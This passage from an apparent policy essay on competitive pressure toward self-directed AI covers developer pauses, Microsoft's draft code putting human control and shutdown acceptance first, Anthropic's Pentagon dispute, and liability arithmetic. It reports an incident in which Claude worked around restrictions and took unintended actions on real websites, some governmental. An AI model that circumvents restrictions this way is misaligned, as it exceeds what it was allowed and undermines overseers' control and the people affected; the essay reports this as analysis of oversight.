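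Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Agreements between developers have the same problem, because if two hold back while a third sells self-directed systems, the third takes customers from both. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, and he welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But Trump has rejected calls for such cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

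A company can also slow down without waiting for its rivals. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models. These are sacrifices for a company competing with others, but they delay customers' access to more capable models without requiring existing models to wait for approval before acting.

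Amodei hopes that such choices will spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks people who join because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work without any agreement, because holding back would help a company hire. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that sceptics saw a possible business strategy when Anthropic said in June that it would explore a coordinated slowdown with governments and competitors. On self-direction, Anthropic has not led a race towards more human approval, because it has made automatic checking the default in Claude Code.

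### Developers that cut back, and a customer that objected

Accidents have persuaded Anthropic to reduce Claude's autonomy in one setting, its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

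This was a sensible response. It restricts Anthropic's own tests, not the agents that customers pay for, so Anthropic loses no sales to competitors. It may make the tests less informative, because customers' agents use the live internet.

THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a September draft of a code for Microsoft's AI products. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model would have to accept being shut down, and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

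A model that follows this code will sometimes give up on tasks that a less careful competitor finishes, so it will look worse on a benchmark that counts only finished tasks. Developers can keep the code despite competition if buyers care about how a system gets its results, and large companies with a lot to lose from a rogue agent may well care. Keeping it will be harder if buyers compare only completion rates and prices.

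Some customers want fewer limits. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports on the company's latest attempt to overturn the designation. In August, another federal court had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

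The dispute was about what the military may use Claude for, not whether Claude should ask before each step. But it makes setting limits riskier for developers, since one that insists on them can lose more than one contract. It also makes a legal limit on military autonomy less likely, because the government would have to enforce the limit and is itself a customer that doesn't want one.

### Making the alternative sell as well

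None of these measures would have to do so much if a less self-directed product sold nearly as well. In the game, the only company with a self-directed system takes 70 points of the market, 20 more than an equal share. If the extra share is *g*, building stops paying when 10 + 40*f* is more than *g*. A smaller advantage therefore makes weaker liability sufficient:

| Market share of the only company with a self-directed system | Share of outsiders' losses the developer must pay to remove the incentive |
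|---|---|
| 60 | Anything above 0% |
| 65 | More than 12.5% |
| 70 | More than 25% |
| 80 | More than 50% |
| 95 | More than 87.5% |

Any real court would have almost no chance of meeting the requirement in the last row, where the gain is 95 points, the same as for the government with the only autonomous weapons in the earlier example. The first row requires hardly any help from the courts.

Improving a tool won't necessarily narrow the gap between it and a self-directed system, because a better model usually helps both. LawZero has yet to show that its proposed predictor, Scientist AI, would be competitive, and others could make it self-directed by running it in a loop that acts on its predictions.

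Improving the approval process is more promising because it helps only the product that asks for approval. A system could explain its plan clearly, group many small steps into one decision, and stop only before steps that can't be undone. A programmer might approve a plan in the morning, check the finished code in the evening and lose little time. But the system would choose and carry out its own steps between those two checks, so a product improved enough to sell as well as a self-directed system would be mostly self-directed itself.
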